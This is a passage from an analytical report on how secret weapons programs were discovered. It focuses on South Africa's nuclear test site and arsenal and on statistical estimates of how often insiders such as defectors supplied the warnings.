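The lag depends heavily on the starting date. Libya confirmed that its program had aimed at nuclear weapons from the mid-1980s, so Khan's first offer, in January 1984, is a reasonable early date. A later option is 1995, when Libya returned to Khan and began to get working equipment.

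| Stage | Event | Who or what revealed it | Years from January 1984 | Years from 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tip | British analysts name Libya as a probable customer, April 2000 | Probably an agent among the suppliers | About 16 | About 5 |
| Confirmation | Seizure of the BBC China's cargo, October 2003 | Interdiction, reportedly guided by Urs Tinner | Nearly 20 | About 8 |
| Public disclosure | Libya's announcement, December 2003 | Self-declaration | Nearly 20 | About 8 |

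The later starting date, 1997, is fairer to the agencies because Khan had sent Libya little more than information before then. They identified Libya as the customer within about three years of the first centrifuge delivery that year, then waited more than three years before stopping a shipment. Moving sooner might have kept equipment out of Libya, but it would also have warned Khan, who was still supplying other countries, that he was being watched.

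## South Africa: a test site seen from space and bombs declared after they were dismantled

Unlike Iraq, Iran, Syria and Libya, South Africa built nuclear weapons, six in all. Soviet and American satellites photographed South Africa's test site in the summer of 1977, probably before the country had enough enriched uranium for a bomb. Outsiders learned the size of its arsenal only when President F.W. de Klerk announced it in March 1993, after South Africa had dismantled the bombs.

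South Africa, one of the world's largest uranium producers, announced its main nuclear plant publicly. In July 1970 Prime Minister John Vorster said the country would build a pilot enrichment plant at Valindaba, near Pretoria. He described its purpose as peaceful and offered to accept safeguards if they would not give away the new enrichment method. But South Africa stayed outside the NPT, so inspectors had no right to enter. According to the CIA's *New Information on South Africa's Nuclear Program* (1983), the weapons program formally began in 1973.

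Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb*, describes a September 1976 CIA article about a senior official of South Africa's Atomic Energy Board who had said the country would have to make an atom bomb. The CIA saw no convincing evidence that it was doing so and thought such remarks might be meant for a foreign audience.

### The message from Moscow

On August 6, 1977, a Soviet representative delivered a message from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, warning President Jimmy Carter that South Africa was preparing to test a nuclear weapon in the Kalahari Desert. Brezhnev asked for "energetic efforts" to stop the test, according to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023). He sent similar warnings to Britain, France and West Germany, and on August 8 the Soviet news agency TASS published the charge.

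That day Warren Christopher (1977), the acting secretary of state, told Carter in a secret memo that the United States had "no evidence" of a test site in the Kalahari or anywhere else in South Africa. He also mentioned a report from December 1976 of "criticality" experiments beside the enrichment plant. These experiments measure how close an arrangement of nuclear material comes to sustaining a chain reaction, and Christopher thought they might be connected with weapons. The report could count as an earlier tip, although reactor designers also do such experiments and it led nobody to the Kalahari.

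On August 10 Christopher forwarded a draft reply asking the Soviets for the site's coordinates, size and layout. American satellites were photographing it by August 12, according to the Wilson Center's *Proliferation Watch* (2013). The next day Philip Farley advised Christopher in *The South African Nuclear Test Issue* (1977) that South Africa had probably built an underground test facility, as the Soviets claimed. The State Department had gone from "no evidence" to planning a confrontation in five days.

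History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR* suggests that the Americans already had satellite images of the site and had not told the British. Christopher had no obvious reason to mislead the president in a secret memo, so if such images existed, analysts had probably not recognized what they showed. Analysts had similarly reexamined American images of Sverdlovsk only after hearing rumors of an accident.

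### What the pictures showed

The site, called Vastrap, lay about 80 kilometers north of Upington. It had two deep shafts about 780 meters apart, a camp and an airfield. In Arms Control Wonk's *Geolocating the Kalahari Test Site* (2015), Jeffrey Lewis writes that he was "mildly shocked" by how little the South Africans had done to hide it. American analysts had noticed this in 1977. That October a US military attaché reported that South Africa had not closed the airspace above the site.

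The analysts underestimated the depth of the second shaft. They counted the pieces of steel casing lying nearby and estimated that it was only 77.5 meters deep, so they speculated that a test of any size would blow a crater in the desert. But the casing was only for the top 75 meters or so, which were sand, and the shaft continued below that through granite.

The following year another analyst looked up the local geology in published sources and also knew that the site had ordered six cutters for drilling granite and returned one unused, a detail that can't have come from a satellite. The analyst used how far each cutter could drill to estimate that the shaft was between 169 and 227 meters deep. IAEA inspectors later measured it at 216 meters. The first shaft was 385 meters deep, more than twice the 1977 estimate.

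*South Africa's Nuclear Options and Decisionmaking Structures*, a 1978 interagency memo from the CIA, dated the start of construction at Vastrap to mid-1976. It called Vastrap only a "probable" test site because South Africa had by then added features that did not belong at one. The most likely explanation, according to the memo, was that South Africa had changed its plans after the world found out about the site.

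### How South Africa answered

Farley wanted France, South Africa's main supplier of nuclear equipment, to join the United States in asking for an immediate visit to the site. South Africa would get only a few days to reply, so that it could not disguise the site. He thought if South Africa agreed, the site would almost certainly be innocent. If it refused but quietly dismantled the site, he thought the United States might accept that, provided South Africa also promised not to test, opened all its nuclear plants to safeguards and joined the NPT.

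South Africa first responded that its program was peaceful. This did not reassure the Americans, because India had said the same about the nuclear device it exploded in 1974. They pressed for an answer covering any kind of nuclear explosion. On August 26 the South African Department of Foreign Affairs (1977) told its embassies that the country had no intention of developing a nuclear weapon and that there would be no nuclear explosive testing "of any kind in South Africa". A British minister was still repeating South Africa's denials to Parliament the following July, according to Hansard (1978).

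South Africa made the promise about testing but did not join the NPT for another fourteen years. Carter's advisers had not expected much more. In *Information Items*, Zbigniew Brzezinski (1977) told the president that the intelligence agencies believed that Vorster might delay a test but that no foreseeable circumstances would end the program.

The agencies were probably wrong to assume that South Africa could test a device within weeks. In January 1980 the CIA and other agencies judged that South Africa had likely finished a device by August 1977 except for its highly enriched uranium. The plant at Valindaba probably did not produce significant amounts of this uranium until late 1978. Unless another country had supplied the uranium, the Soviet warning came more than a year before South Africa could have set off a bomb.

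### Did Dieter Gerhardt lead the Soviets to the site?

Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval officer, spied for Soviet military intelligence until his arrest in January 1983. He had worked at defense headquarters in Pretoria and later commanded the Simon's Town naval base. In an account published by the Mail & Guardian, he said he hated apartheid and offered his help to South African communists. Moscow then ordered him to stay in the armed forces.

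Gerhardt told the journalist Ronen Bergman that he was the source of the Soviet intelligence about the Kalahari test site. In the more usual account, which Lewis also gives, the satellite Cosmos 922 photographed the site on July 3 and 4, 1977, and the Soviets sent Cosmos 932 for a second look. According to the Wilson Center's *Spies in South Africa*, satellite images alerted the Soviets, and a naval officer working for them, evidently Gerhardt, then confirmed on the ground what the site was for.

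Nongqai, a South African publication, reverses that order, saying that Gerhardt talked his way into a visit to Vastrap and that his report prompted the satellite observation. But it does not clearly date the visit, and mentions it alongside events of 1978. A visit that year would have been too late to prompt the Soviet discovery.

Brezhnev's message to Carter does not establish whether the Soviets learned of the site from a satellite or an agent. Later summaries say it reported what a satellite had seen, but according to a contemporary newspaper report, *S.A. action eases East-West strain*, Brezhnev did not name his source. An American intelligence official credited improvements in Soviet satellite photography, but he was presumably guessing. If Moscow had an agent to protect, it would have been glad to let him believe that.

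A tip from Gerhardt would explain why a Soviet satellite was photographing an empty part of the Kalahari, but so would a routine survey of the region. The judge heard his case in private and sealed the records, so the main public evidence that his tip came first is his own claim. It seems more likely that the satellite found the site and Gerhardt then helped the Soviets interpret and confirm the discovery. He still counts as an insider if he really visited Vastrap with permission.

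### Why finding the site did not reveal the arsenal

South Africa could build bombs without using Vastrap. The 1978 memo explained that a gun-type weapon, which fires one piece of uranium into another, is fairly easy to develop and, although it wastes uranium, good enough for a small arsenal. South Africa assembled six weapons in the 1980s and kept the nuclear and non-nuclear parts in separate vaults, where satellites couldn't see them. By persuading South Africa not to test, the United States had removed its best chance of finding out whether the weapons existed, because there was no explosion to detect.

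Analysts could easily see the enrichment plant but not what it produced. The 1978 memo drew on aerial photographs taken during construction, which showed room for about 329 groups of equipment, and on some pictures South Africa had published. Analysts did not know how the uranium flowed between the groups. In one model, the plant could reach 90 percent enrichment in a single pass, while another required several passes and made high enrichment harder.

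They still made a good argument that the plant's most likely purpose was to produce highly enriched uranium. It was much bigger than a demonstration required, yet too small to fuel even one of the two power reactors that South Africa was building near Cape Town. But their estimate that it could probably make several hundred kilograms a year was far too high as a guide to the arsenal. At 50 to 60 kilograms each, all seven weapons that South Africa eventually planned would have needed 350 to 420 kilograms, about what the analysts thought the plant might produce in a year or two.

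US agencies became more confident in the 1980s that South Africa could make nuclear weapons, but their estimates did not become much more precise. In January 1980 they thought that it had enough uranium for "one or several devices". The CIA concluded in a 1983 report that South Africa either had nuclear devices or could assemble them quickly. The report relied on new information that Richelson thinks almost certainly came from a human source. But the source knew mostly about past work, and the agency had no direct information about the weapons work after the discovery of the test site. The public version of the report does not identify the source, so it is unclear whether he or she was an insider who had worked in the program.

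The CIA's *Trends in South Africa's Nuclear Security Policies and Programs* (1984) judged that South Africa could probably produce nuclear weapons "on short notice". The agencies believed it had stockpiled components for several devices. This was close to the truth, but they may not have known that South Africa's leaders had decided to build seven weapons.

The United States also had a political reason to keep quiet about what it knew. The Reagan administration wanted to cooperate with the white minority government, and the 1984 estimate warned that revelations about the bomb would strengthen the campaign for sanctions.

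Spies were not a reliable way to expose the program. Niël Barnard, South Africa's intelligence chief in the 1980s, said that a Polish intelligence officer had worked for almost fifteen years at Armscor, the state company that built the bombs. The South Africans watched him and fed him misleading information for four years before expelling him. Nothing public shows that he learned about the arsenal. American diplomats in Pretoria flew around the country in an embassy plane with a hidden camera until South Africa discovered the camera in April 1979 and expelled three military attachés.

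### The flash over the South Atlantic

On September 22, 1979, an American Vela satellite, designed to detect nuclear explosions, recorded a double flash of light over the South Atlantic. A nuclear explosion in the air produces two flashes because its shock wave briefly hides the fireball. Vela satellites had detected the same pattern more than forty times before, each time from a nuclear test.

A White House panel concluded that the most likely cause this time was an object hitting the satellite. A CIA-sponsored panel of scientists, the DIA and analysts at several nuclear laboratories thought a test was likely. History News Network reports that a senior intelligence official later dismissed the White House study as a "whitewash". A radio observatory in Puerto Rico had also detected a disturbance in the upper atmosphere. The National Security Archive's *Vela Incident* (2016) supports the view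 that it was a test.

It is less clear who would have carried out a test. The Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa A-Arms Program Since '70s Told* (1990) reported that declassified CIA documents described South Africa as almost certainly responsible. But the CIA's main study followed White House instructions to assume that a bomb had exploded and work out whose it was, so it is not independent evidence of an explosion. In 1992 the State Department's intelligence bureau gave two reasons to think that South Africa was not responsible, and de Klerk denied that his country had ever tested a bomb. Israel, perhaps with South African help, is a more plausible candidate. Either way, the flash did not reveal how many weapons South Africa had.

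### Dismantlement and de Klerk's announcement

De Klerk became president in 1989, when many South African leaders saw that apartheid could not last. The government began to dismantle the weapons program late that year and joined the NPT in July 1991. It then had to declare its nuclear material to the IAEA, but not what it had used that material for.

The declaration included a large stock of weapons-grade uranium metal at the Pelindaba nuclear center, next to the enrichment plant. Inspectors suspected it came from a weapons program, but confidentiality rules kept them from saying so publicly. Some of what they found leaked to the press anyway, and in late 1992 the African National Congress, which was negotiating an end to white rule, stepped up its demands for the truth.

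On March 24, 1993, de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and started a seventh. He said their purpose had been deterrence and invited the IAEA to verify his account. The CIA's *South Africa* described the announcement as an attempt to end scrutiny at home and abroad. It was much fuller than Boris Yeltsin's partial confession about Soviet germ weapons, but the government had been in the NPT for almost two years without disclosing the program.

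### Checking the uranium

Because the weapons no longer existed, IAEA inspectors used the enrichment plant's operating records to estimate how much highly enriched uranium it could have made, and compared this with what South Africa had declared. After de Klerk's speech, they also checked records of the uranium that had gone into the weapons and been recovered from them. They also visited Vastrap, where South Africa had buried the second shaft so thoroughly that they had to search for it.

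The calculation works because an enrichment plant does not create or destroy uranium-235, so whatever goes in must come out in either the product or the waste. In the National Academies' example, 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium contains 7 kilograms of uranium-235. The 4 kilograms of product, enriched to 90 percent, contain 3.6 kilograms of it. The other 3.4 should be in the 996 kilograms of waste, a concentration of about 0.34 percent.

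A small error in measuring the waste therefore matters a lot. If inspectors misjudged its average enrichment by only 0.02 percentage points, they would miscount 0.2 kilograms of uranium-235, or between 5 and 6 percent of the amount in the product. Six South African weapons needed about 300 to 360 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The same percentage error in that amount would be 17 to 20 kilograms, not far below the IAEA's figure of 25 kilograms for a first bomb. These figures are only illustrative, but a plant that had run for years with frequent technical trouble was hard to audit.

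American agencies argued about the declaration throughout 1992. The CIA's Nonproliferation Center suspected that South Africa had understated its production. The State Department's intelligence bureau replied that South Africa had reportedly kept poor operating records, so gaps did not necessarily mean deception. It thought a hidden underground store was very unlikely and that any missing uranium was more likely to have gone abroad.

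In September 1993 the IAEA concluded that the amount South Africa had declared was consistent with what the plant could have produced. That made serious cheating unlikely but did not rule out a discrepancy of a few kilograms. Other governments' declarations have later proved incomplete, but Richelson found in 2006 that no evidence of deception had emerged since the end of white rule. That lack of evidence is more reassuring because the new government had little reason to protect its predecessor's secrets.

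### How long detection took

Each lag here is measured from 1973, the CIA's date for the start of the weapons program. Measuring from 1974, de Klerk's date, would make each one a year shorter.

| Stage | Event | Years from 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| First tip | Brezhnev's message, August 1977 | About 4 |
| Public disclosure, early reading | TASS report, August 1977 | About 4 |
| Public disclosure, late reading | De Klerk's announcement, March 1993 | About 20 |
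| Confirmation of the arsenal | De Klerk's announcement and the IAEA's checks, 1993 | About 20 |

The early date for public disclosure is defensible because the Soviet charge was largely right and the United States soon confirmed much of it. But the charge concerned preparations for a test, and South Africa denied it. No outsider could say with confidence that the country had an arsenal, or how big it was, until de Klerk disclosed it more than fifteen years later.

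Satellites found the test site quickly because a deep shaft with a camp and an airfield in an empty desert has few innocent explanations. To work out the size of the arsenal, outsiders needed to know how well one plant had run over more than a decade and where its product had gone. No well-placed employee is publicly known to have revealed this while the weapons existed. The IAEA learned it from South Africa's own records, which the government handed over after giving up the bombs.

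## What share of the warnings insiders supplied, and how early

Only the Soviet program has a firmly documented case of a willing insider supplying the decisive evidence. Insiders may have given the first tip about as many as five of the other six programs, but governments have never said where most of those tips came from.

A dagger (†) marks an entry that someone could reasonably date or attribute differently. The last column gives the number of years from the program's start to the first tip, the confirmation and the public disclosure, in that order.

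| Program | Start | First tip | Confirmation | Public disclosure | Lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological | End of 1971† | October 1979: accident, reported by émigrés† | October 1989: defector | Early 1980: press reports, or May 1992: self-declaration† | 8, 18, 8 or 20.5 |
| Iraq nuclear | June 1981 | Mid-1988: suspicious purchases, or May 1991: defector† | June and July 1991: inspection, with a defector's help† | June 1991: press reports of the defector's account† | 7 or 10, 10, 10 |
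| Iraq biological | 1983† | Before January 1991: unknown† | April to August 1995: inspection and self-declaration† | April to July 1995: inspectors' report, then self-declaration | Up to 8, 12, 12 |
| Iran nuclear | About 1987 | 2001: satellite images and purchasing data, perhaps agents† | 2003: inspection, partly on an exile group's lead† | August 2002: exile group, perhaps relaying insiders† | 14, 16, 15 |
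| Syria nuclear | About 2001 | 2005: unknown† | Spring 2007: stolen files, or an agent† | October 2007: press reports citing officials | 4, 6, 6.5 |
| Libya nuclear | 1984 or 1995† | April 2000: probably an informant among suppliers† | October 2003: interdiction, reportedly guided by such an informant† | December 2003: self-declaration | 16 or 5, 20 or 8, 20 or 8 |
| South Africa nuclear | 1973 | August 1977: satellite, perhaps an agent† | 1993: self-declaration and inspection† | August 1977: Soviet news agency, or March 1993: self-declaration† | 4, 20, 4 or 20 |

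Some of these disputes affect only the dates. Zilinskas traces the Soviet biological weapons program back to about 1928, which would mean Vladimir Pasechnik defected about 61 years after it began. But for most of that time no treaty banned countries from having such weapons.

In South Africa, confirmation of the Kalahari test site can be dated to August 14, 1977, though the later date is better for the arsenal. On that day in August, the U.S. State Department (1977) told France that technical intelligence had confirmed a facility with many of the features of an underground test site. President Carter soon discussed the site at a press conference, which the Wilson Center's *Telegram from South African Embassy in the US* (1977) describes.

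### Counting insiders at each stage

The narrow count covers people who worked inside a country's own program and chose to talk, as defectors or recruited agents. The broad count adds exile groups, informants among foreign suppliers, and stolen files. Urs Tinner, the Swiss engineer who informed on Libya's suppliers, appears only in the broad count because he never worked for Libya's government.

In each range below, the low figure counts only firm entries. The high figure adds every case in which an insider might have supplied the information, guided the people who found it, or forced a government to act. The best reading uses the most likely source for each entry and credits only whoever supplied the information itself.

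| Stage | Narrow range | Narrow, best reading | Broad range | Broad, best reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tip | 0 to 5 of 7 | 1 | 0 to 7 of 7 | 2 |
| Confirmation | 1 to 4 of 7 | 1 | 2 to 6 of 7 | 2 |
| Public disclosure | 0 to 2 of 7 | 1 | 1 to 3 of 7 | 2 |
| At least one stage | 1 to 6 of 7 | 2 | 3 to 7 of 7 | 5 |

In the narrow best reading, the only first tip came from the engineer who told the Americans about Iraq's calutrons. That reading leaves out the earlier centrifuge purchases, which led nobody to the main plant.

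The other four possible insiders are much less certain. Nobody has said publicly how US agencies first learned of Iraq's germ weapons or what pointed them to eastern Syria. In Iran the evidence is Hassan Rouhani's remark about spies in the atomic energy organization. In South Africa it is mainly the word of Dieter Gerhardt, the naval officer who spied for Moscow. The broad best reading adds the probable informant among Libya's suppliers but leaves out the émigré newspaper that first reported the Sverdlovsk outbreak, because nothing suggests its story came from anyone in the weapons program.

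Pasechnik is the only firm entry in the narrow count for confirmation. The photographs of Syria's reactor belong in the broad count whether Israel stole them or a Syrian scientist handed them over. The high figures also include Hussein Kamel, because his flight prompted Iraq's admission about filled weapons. They exclude the South African workers whom the IAEA interviewed in 1993, because those workers were not revealing a secret. According to the National Academies, the government had given inspectors a list of the people involved and permission to question them.

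No insider in the seven cases is known to have gone to the press before the program became public. The Iraqi engineer gets credit for a disclosure only because newspapers reported what he had told the Americans. If insiders supplied the information for the Iranian exiles' press conference, they left the exiles to present it.

### How little seven cases can prove

On the best reading, willing insiders supplied at least one stage in 2 of the 7 programs, or 29 percent. With so few cases, the long-run share could easily be much higher or lower. A Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range of long-run shares reasonably consistent with this result. At the 95 percent level, it includes every share whose expected count is within 1.96 standard deviations of the actual count.

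The interval for the long-run share runs from about 8 to 64 percent. At either end, a count of 2 among seven programs would be about two standard deviations from the expected count. If the share were 64 percent, the expected count would be about 4.5, with a standard deviation of about 1.27. If it were 8 percent, the expected count would be about 0.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

The same method gives these intervals for the other counts:

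| Count | Share | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 7 | 0 percent | 0 to 35 percent |
| 1 of 7 | 14 percent | 3 to 51 percent |
| 2 of 7 | 29 percent | 8 to 64 percent |
| 3 of 7 | 43 percent | 16 to 75 percent |
| 4 of 7 | 57 percent | 25 to 84 percent |
| 5 of 7 | 71 percent | 36 to 92 percent |
| 6 of 7 | 86 percent | 49 to 97 percent |
| 7 of 7 | 100 percent | 65 to 100 percent |

On the best readings, willing insiders supplied 14 percent of first tips, and the same share of confirmations and of public disclosures (interval 3 to 51 percent for each). On the broad count, insiders supplied 29 percent at each stage (interval 8 to 64 percent). Broadly defined insiders supplied at least one stage in 71 percent of programs (interval 36 to 92 percent).

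The disputed entries matter at least as much as the small sample. For first tips on the narrow count, the low figure of 0 gives an interval that ends at 35 percent, and the high figure of 5 gives one that starts at 36 percent, so the two do not overlap. The answer could change from "rarely" to "usually" depending on who a few unnamed sources were.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because they assume that the programs are independent draws from a common pool. Iraq appears twice, and Iran and Libya bought from the same smuggling network, so one agent inside it could have exposed both. The seven also include only programs that somebody eventually found. Measuring a share of about 29 percent to within 10 percentage points would take about 80 independent cases.

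Insiders can make a difference, as Pasechnik did by changing what two governments were prepared to do. But a large staff does not guarantee an early warning. Among tens of thousands of Soviet employees, there was no known decisive defector for almost eighteen years.

### Mauricio Baker's count of intelligence tips

Baker got a much higher figure by asking who had prompted the IAEA to investigate. He looked at Syria, North Korea, Iran and Iraq, where the agency's inspectors had investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In the first three, they did so mainly or entirely because national intelligence agencies had tipped them off. In Iraq, they were using special powers the Security Council had granted after the Gulf War. Baker found no country where the agency's ordinary procedures had been the main reason for the investigation.

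In Baker's count, intelligence agencies passed on a tip in three of four countries, or 75 percent (Wilson interval 30 to 95 percent). Baker describes the agencies as having "spies and satellites" and does not separate the two in his count, so insiders could have supplied anywhere from none to all three of the tips. In Syria, the agencies relied on satellite images and on photographs that Israel had probably stolen. In Iran, they had images and purchasing data, and perhaps agents as well.

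His count also leaves out Libya, where inspectors visited sites that the government had already admitted to, and it does not cover biological weapons.

Baker's finding is more useful as evidence of where insiders take their information. He acknowledges that whistleblowers may sometimes have contacted the IAEA, but the best-known insiders in these seven cases went to governments. Pasechnik walked into a British embassy, the Iraqi engineer drove to a US checkpoint, and Tinner worked for the CIA. An inspectorate that waited for employees to approach it would have missed all three.

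### One source points, another proves

In all seven programs, the evidence that led outsiders to the hidden work was different from the evidence that proved it. In Iraq, a defector told outsiders about the work, and cameras and laboratories provided the proof. Satellite images led outsiders to the work in Syria, which was proved by photographs from inside the building.

A rumor, an odd purchase or an unnamed agent may be enough to justify a search, because little is lost if a satellite pass finds nothing. Proof has to persuade people who have good reasons for doubt, including other governments and independent scientists. In the nuclear cases, it usually came from something outsiders could examine for themselves, such as enriched uranium dust or a crate of centrifuge parts. In the Soviet program, proof rested mainly on one man's testimony, because outsiders could not tell from the laboratories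 what the research was for.

The time between a warning and its confirmation depended largely on whether anyone could reach the site. The United States took about a week to check the Soviet claim about the Kalahari by satellite. *S.A. action eases East-West strain* reports that by August 15, 1977, Carter had privately told Leonid Brezhnev that American reconnaissance confirmed the claim. In Iraq, where inspectors were already present, confirmation came within about two months of the engineer's defection.

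Foreign scientists could not investigate the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk until the Soviet Union had collapsed, and tracing the anthrax took fifteen years. Matthew Meselson's study, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), found that livestock had also died of anthrax, farther out along the same line as the human victims. Villagers and local vets presumably knew about the animals in 1979, but outsiders could not use that evidence without going there.

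Requiring a second source also protects against liars. Curveball, the Iraqi who made up the story about mobile germ laboratories, supplied plenty of leads, but nobody ever found proof. The damage came from governments that treated his claims as proof.

Most discoveries needed both steps, so the shares above do not measure how much credit insiders deserve. The Iraqi engineer probably only sped up the discovery of the calutrons, and without inspectors in Iraq, his account might have gone unconfirmed for years.

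### Which sources came earliest

The median lag was about 8 years to the first tip and about 16 years to confirmation. If the most favorable dates are used throughout, such as 1975 for the Soviet program and 1995 for Libya, the median lag to the first tip falls to about 5 years.

| Source type | What it supplied | Years from the program's start |
|---|---|---|
| Willing insider | Iraq nuclear, first tip; Soviet, confirmation | 10; 18 |
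| Informant among suppliers | Libya, first tip | 16 or 5 |
| Exile group | Iran, public disclosure | 15 |
| Stolen files | Syria, confirmation | 6 |
| Satellite | South Africa, first tip; Iran, first tip (with purchasing data) | 4; 14 |
| Suspicious purchases | Iraq nuclear, early reading of first tip | 7 |
| Accident | Soviet, first tip | 8 |
| Inspection | Iraq nuclear, Iraq biological and Iran, confirmation | 10; 12; 16 |
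| Interdiction | Libya, confirmation | 20 or 8 |
| Self-declaration | Libya, South Africa and Soviet, public disclosure | 20 or 8; 20; 20.5 |

Most source types have only one or two entries, so willing insiders appear slow only in a comparison of individual cases. The comparison also mixes first tips with confirmations, which naturally come later.

Counting from the start of a program makes satellites look slower than they were, because they can't photograph decisions or design work. Iran's program was more than a decade old before there was a large excavation to see at Natanz. The first tip came about one year after construction began, both at Natanz and at South Africa's test site. Satellites did worse where the builders had disguised the site, as in Syria, or where analysts had the wrong idea of what to look for, as at Tarmiya in Iraq.

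The years since a program began may be the wrong thing to measure for insiders. Pasechnik defected two weeks before the Berlin Wall fell, and the Iraqi engineer left after his country had lost a war. Both had probably known for years what they were working on. The dates reflect when they could leave safely, or when they stopped believing in the government, at least as much as how long an employee takes to develop doubts.

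Self-declarations came last in most cases, usually after a change of leader or under heavy foreign pressure. Iraq admitted to its germ weapons sooner, after about 12 years, because inspectors had already shown that its story was impossible.

### Whether the warning came before a usable weapon

A long lag does not matter much if the program is making little progress. Libya's was about 16 years old at the first tip and almost 20 when it was confirmed, and it had not enriched any uranium. Iraq's germ program began large-scale production only six years after its restart, so a first tip after eight years would have been too late to prevent that production.

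| Program | First tip before a usable weapon? | Confirmation before a usable weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological | No | No |
| Iraq nuclear | Yes | Yes |
| Iraq biological | Unclear | No |
| Iran nuclear | Yes | Yes |
| Syria nuclear | Yes | Yes |
| Libya nuclear | Yes | Yes |
| South Africa nuclear | Yes | No |

The first tip therefore came in time in five or six of the seven programs, and confirmation came in time in four. All four were nuclear programs in countries that had joined the NPT. This fits Baker's wider finding that when the older safeguards missed a secret facility, the weapons program behind it was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. South Africa, which had not joined the treaty, built its bombs after the first tip and took them apart before the program was confirmed.

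Neither biological program was confirmed in time, as one would expect given that germ weapons are easier to hide than nuclear ones, but two cases are too few to establish a rule.

The Soviet Union already had biological weapons when it expanded its program, but Pasechnik's warning may have come before the newest ones reached the arsenal. Leitenberg writes that by 1990 the Soviets had proof-tested 13 agents and their delivery systems. The stockpiles still contained only genetically unmodified strains. According to a 2013 University of Maryland slide presentation, the newer agents were tested and ready by 1990.

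Leitenberg also found that the Politburo had been discussing whether to destroy the stockpiles since November 1986, three years before Pasechnik defected. The University of Maryland slides attribute these discussions to talks on a chemical weapons treaty, which raised the prospect of foreign visits. Destruction apparently did not start until late 1989, around the time Pasechnik left. The timing suggests a link, but the published record does not show that his defection caused the destruction.

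Probably no willing employee exposed any of these programs while it was still running and before it had produced a usable weapon. The Iraqi engineer came closest, but by then bombing had already stopped the plants. Rouhani's remark about spies, if true, would make Iran an exception. The broad count is higher because it includes the photographs of Syria's reactor and the informants among Libya's suppliers, both of which helped outsiders act in time.

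### How rarely Soviet employees defected

The Soviet program was large enough, and is well enough documented, to allow a rough estimate of its defection rate. It produced one decisive defector in the roughly 18 years between the end of 1971 and October 1989. If about 30,000 people worked in it throughout, the rate was one decisive defection per 540,000 employee-years.

The figure of 30,000 could refer to the whole program or to Biopreparat alone, depending on the source. The Federation of American Scientists puts the whole program at 25,000 to 32,000 people at its peak. Smithson gives about 30,000 for Biopreparat, out of a total of 65,000. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports Ken Alibek's higher figures of about 70,000 people in all and 40,000 in Biopreparat, including some 9,000 scientists and engineers.

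The calculation also assumes that staff numbers stayed constant, that every employee was equally likely to defect, and that only a defection that settled the matter should count. Changing who counts as an employee has the largest effect:

| People counted | Employee-years per decisive defection |
|---|---|
| 70,000, Alibek's total | 1.26 million |
| 65,000, Smithson's total | 1.17 million |
| 30,000 throughout | 540,000 |
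| Steady growth from zero to 30,000 | 270,000 |
| 9,000 Biopreparat scientists and engineers | 162,000 |
| About 214 people cleared to know the work was offensive | 3,900 |

The last row applies the proportion at the virus institute Vector, 30 of 4,200, to a staff of 30,000, which makes the rate about 140 times the basic estimate.

The number of potential defectors is probably between 214 and 30,000. According to the University of Maryland slides, Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, thought that only someone very naive could fail to understand what the work was for. But employees could guess that the work was military without knowing that it was illegal. Biopreparat scientists said nobody had told them about the treaty. The newspaper *Pravda* reported that it had entered into force but did not print the article containing the ban. Managers at the Ministry of Defense's institutes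 did tell scientists about the treaty, but added that the Americans were violating it. An employee who believed that would have had little reason to report anything.

Even with an agreed number of employees, a single defection gives only a very rough estimate of the underlying rate. If defections happen at random and the count stops at the first one, the 95 percent interval for the rate runs from about one per 150,000 employee-years to one per 21 million.

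For comparison, Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated how often insiders leak secrets, on purpose or by accident, from three American scandals: mass surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA), the Tuskegee study that left Black men's syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that by the time each secret came out, the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 percent. For the NSA, with 30,000 staff and six years of secrecy, this gives a minimum of about 4 leaks per million people per year. Tuskegee gives almost the same figure, and the FBI case gives one about 60 times as high. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, later fixed an error in his equations for groups whose size changes, but the error does not affect estimates that assume a constant staff.

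Applying Grimes's formula to 30,000 Soviet employees over 18 years gives about 1.3 per million, a third of the NSA figure. The difference is smaller than one might expect between a police state and a country with a free press, but each figure rests on a single leak. Grimes also deliberately used high staff numbers, counting everyone at the NSA when far fewer people would have known about the surveillance. Because both estimates use only secrets that came out, they probably overstate how often secrets leak.

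The rate also changes sharply with political conditions. Leitenberg mentions more defections from the Soviet program by September 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up, and Alibek left that fall. Iraq's nuclear program employed about 27,000 people for up to ten years, or at most 270,000 employee-years, and no insider is publicly known to have exposed the calutrons in that time. After the war, at least three people with detailed knowledge fled within seven months. Even if all 27,000 still worked there, that would be one defection per about 5,000 employee-years. At that rate, the decade before the war could have produced about 50 defectors.

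The estimated chance of a decisive defector from South Africa's nuclear weapons program depends heavily on which employees are used to calculate the defection rate. The program never employed more than 300 people at once, so over about 15 years it accumulated at most 4,500 employee-years. At one defection per 540,000 employee-years, the chance of a decisive defector was less than 1 percent. At one per 3,900, the rate for people who knew what they were working on, it was about 70 percent. No such defector is publicly known, an outcome that would be almost certain at the lower rate and not very surprising at the higher one.

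## Secret sources, undetected programs and cases beyond the six countries

Willing insiders supplied information for at least one stage of discovery in two of the seven programs (29 percent). Even if that figure describes the public record correctly, it may misstate how often insiders expose secret programs. Intelligence agencies conceal their sources, nobody can count programs that stayed hidden, and famous cases may be unlike ordinary ones.

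### When agencies hide their sources

An intelligence agency can safely credit a satellite with what an agent discovered, because every government knows about satellites. Revealing the agent could get him killed. A Syrian chemist reportedly gave the CIA information on his country's chemical weapons for about 14 years. His story became public only in 2021, about two decades after Syria executed him.

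Agencies can also mislead by attributing intercepted communications to human spies. During the Second World War, Britain disguised decoded German messages as reports from an invented spy called Boniface. An agency could do the same today to protect a phone tap. Former officials also have an interest in crediting their spies, as George Tenet did in his memoir.

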